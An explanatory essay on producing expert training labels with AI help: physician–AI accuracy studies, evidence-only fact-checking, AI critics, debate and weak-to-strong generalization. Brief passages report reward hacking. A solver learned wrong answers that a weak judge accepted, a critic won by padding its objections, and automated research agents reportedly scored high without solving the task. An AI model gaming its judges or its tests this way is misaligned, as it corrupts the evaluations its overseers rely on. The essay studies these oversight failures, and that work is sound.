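These results may not carry over to professional work. A judge who hasn't read a text can learn the decisive fact from a debater who has, but a generalist judging a treatment plan can read the whole patient record and still not understand it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when debaters had no extra information, judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

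### Physicians with an AI assistant

More recent experiments use credentialed experts as the judges. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 test questions. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI assistant called CORA, along with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

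With AI assistance, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

But CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, judging from the reported counts. A developer that wanted the most accurate labels for these questions would have done better using CORA alone. The questions came from existing benchmarks, which the underlying model may have seen in training, so CORA's lead might be smaller on new cases.

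Physicians improve on an assistant's labels only when they reject its mistakes. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong, and physicians kept their own answer in 31. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. A physician could likewise accept an assistant's mistaken recommendation to give the full 780 mEq of bicarbonate if it cited a textbook page with the formula.

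These numbers are small, and the researchers did not choose at random which wrong answers got convincing sources. Some questions may be confusing enough both to produce a plausible source and to leave a physician unsure. Still, many physicians gave up correct answers even though all of them had recorded an answer before seeing CORA's, a common precaution against deference.

Randomised trials summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) also found that adding a physician to a model doesn't necessarily improve on the model. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In their later trial on managing patients' treatment, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat the model alone. In 2026, Everett and colleagues tested giving the AI's opinion either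 first or second. Both orders helped physicians, but physicians working with the AI again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

Experts follow wrong advice at varying rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI.

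| Task | Decisions | Right only with AI | Right only without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 736 | 110 (14.9%) | 23 (3.1%) |
| Tumour-cell estimates | 560 | 29 (5.2%) | 38 (6.8%) |
| Lung pathology | 5,264 | more than 32 | 32 (0.6%) |

On the tumour-cell task, AI advice worsened more judgments than it corrected. Time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

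The difference between the lung pathologists and the dermatologists is much smaller than in the table when only the AI's wrong predictions are counted. The pathologists look much more resistant in the table, but the AI rarely gave them a wrong prediction. It was wrong in only 120 decisions, and in 12 of those (10%) the pathologists' accuracy suffered because they adopted its mistake. The dermatologists abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong (18%).

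Experts can also fail to object to an AI's mistake without adopting it themselves. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If an AI judge got 100 of 1,000 ratings wrong, experts at these rates would catch 44 errors, miss 56, and object to 90 correct ratings. A developer that discarded every rating they objected to would lose about two correct ratings for every wrong one removed.

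### Showing evidence without a verdict

An assistant can present evidence and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with crowdworkers who checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Judged against labels from carefully selected human raters, an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers and 80.6% for their majority vote.

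The researchers first kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and gave workers the other 280 sentences. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the AI's verdicts with the workers' raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

The researchers then tried nine forms of AI help on the sentences the AI found difficult. Only one clearly improved the average worker's accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed search results and quotations from web pages, but not the AI's reasoning or conclusion. Workers who also saw the reasoning and conclusion were up to 86% accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Quotations alone did not cause this drop. With this form of help and majority voting, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%.

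Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the assistant. The same risk arises when a vendor asks people to correct AI-generated labels. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) says that this is faster and cheaper than labelling from scratch but can make people too willing to accept the AI's suggestions. Handshake's researchers recommend having experts review AI-written rubrics, which also calls for caution because a physician who reads a finished, well-written list may not think of what is missing.

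In a later round, after the workers had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. Their unaided accuracy on the whole set had by then risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Help designed for beginners may therefore not help specialists, so developers would have to test it again with the experts they hire.

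### Critics that find real faults and invent others

In long professional work, finding a fault may take an expert much longer than recognising it once it has been pointed out. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines how well AI critics find faults in scientific papers. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, models that are now about a year old.

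| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI critics could help an expert notice more, since about a quarter of their criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. They also made more mistakes than the best human reviewer. If each of five criticisms has an 84% chance of being right, independently of the others, there is a 58% chance that at least one is wrong. Many of the wrong criticisms came from not knowing the conventions of a narrow field, losing track of material across long files, or exaggerating minor problems. A generalist may accept an objection to a standard method that a scientist from the field could dismiss.

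Even these scientists' judgments were an imperfect standard. When two of them graded the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. The study also measured only the quality of the criticisms, not whether reading them helped anyone judge a paper more accurately.

Mathematicians already use AI assistance when they have too much to read. The Ramanujan Challenge, a set of research problems in number theory, attracted 228 submissions with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert reviewers received AI summaries listing possible faults. The reviewers still evaluated the proofs and code in full and also used the AI coding tool Codex.

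The mathematicians' verdicts then became the standard for judging AI graders. This standard is less independent than the one in sandwiching, because the mathematicians and the AI graders could both miss a gap that AI models tend to overlook. Giving AI graders similar summaries listing faults reduced wrongly favorable verdicts on written proofs from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts. But the graders also rejected more correct proofs, and their agreement with the mathematicians fell slightly, from 66.2% to 63.3%.

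Google DeepMind has also used critics in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the model also learned to criticise its own solutions and earned a reward for persuading the judge that they were wrong. The solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training with an answer key gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic also kept the judge reliable for longer, whereas without it the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted.

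A critic that earns rewards for persuasion may learn to invent faults. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored long text. The researchers solved this by penalizing critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 150 or lower, which may be too short to explain a subtle error. They were able to notice that the critic was misleading the judge because mathematics problems have answer keys. In medicine, they would have needed physicians to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

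### Debate before people without the relevant expertise

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 507 people in five experiments in 2026. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about technologies that few people know well. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements in three short turns. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

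Debate corrected some false beliefs, but judges were right only 57.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about ten points. Labels this unreliable would be of little use for training unless a developer combined many of them. Weighting the judges' votes by their confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges did not improve it.

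Other results are just as mixed. Jain and colleagues found that a one-round debate neither helped nor harmed their fact-checkers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. But when Carro and colleagues used AI judges without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant.

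Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Elasky and others that debate helps an AI judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If this also holds for people, a physician would gain little from a debate between models that know less medicine. Debate would become more useful as models came to know more medicine than physicians, but physicians would then be less able to check whether it had led them to the right answer.

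### Learning from an imperfect expert

Experts' labels may be good enough for training even when they contain mistakes. Burns and colleagues studied this possibility, which they called weak-to-strong generalization, in 2023. They used a weaker model in place of a human supervisor and trained a stronger model on its labels to see whether the stronger model could become more accurate than the weaker one.

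A student model can surpass its teacher because it already learned a great deal in pre-training and mainly needs the labels to learn which of that knowledge to use. It can still do so when physicians' labels contain random mistakes, but if the physicians all follow the same outdated dosing rule, the model will probably learn that rule too.

Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

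gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the physicians are right 80% of the time, a model trained on their labels is right 88% of the time, and the same model trained on correct labels is right 95% of the time, then the model trained on the physicians' labels has recovered 8 of the 15 percentage points, or 53% of the gap.

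In 2026 AI agents improved on human researchers' results on one such task, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents then recovered 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion.

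Physicians' imperfect labels may work less well than the 97% suggests, because the student was small and a weak model's mistakes may be less consistent than those of physicians who trained in the same tradition. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the gains vanished in production. The agents sometimes found unexpected ways to earn a high score without solving the problem. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in such research is moving from inventing and running experiments to designing tests that agents can't exploit. In specialist fields, those tests need experts to supply some correct answers, without which nobody can calculate the recovered gap.

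### What the methods mean for the demand for experts

If generalists with AI assistance could match physicians, developers would need physicians mainly to write and answer test questions. Debate is far from making this possible, since judges without relevant expertise were right less than 60% of the time. For now, developers have little reason to expect it to replace experts in medicine or law.

Using people only where an AI judge is unsure has better support and could greatly reduce the hours of expert work developers need. Jain and colleagues sent 15% of the sentences to people. If the same share applied to 100,000 medical labels at ten minutes each, physicians would work about 2,400 hours instead of 16,700. The developer should also have physicians check a random sample of the confident labels, because an AI judge can be confident and wrong. Checking 2,000 would add about 330 hours.

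The remaining cases would be harder than average, so the developer would want better physicians for them. Even at $300 an hour, their work would cost about $830,000, half the $1.67 million for labelling everything at $100 an hour. The saving depends on physicians still being more accurate than the AI on these cases. A developer would have to check this first for the dermatology questions, where CORA outperformed assisted physicians overall.

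AI critics mostly change the expert's task from searching a long report for faults to deciding which of the critic's objections are valid. This could let one person check more work, but it requires someone who knows the field well enough to reject a plausible false objection and who will still look for faults the critic missed. Planted errors like those in *EduPanel* could help a vendor find such people.

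Weak-to-strong training would make perfect labels less important. A developer could spend less on having a second and third physician review every item, and more on hiring physicians from different hospitals and traditions, who are less likely to make the same mistakes. The developer would still need a smaller set of carefully checked answers to test whether the model had learned the medicine or the physicians' shared errors.
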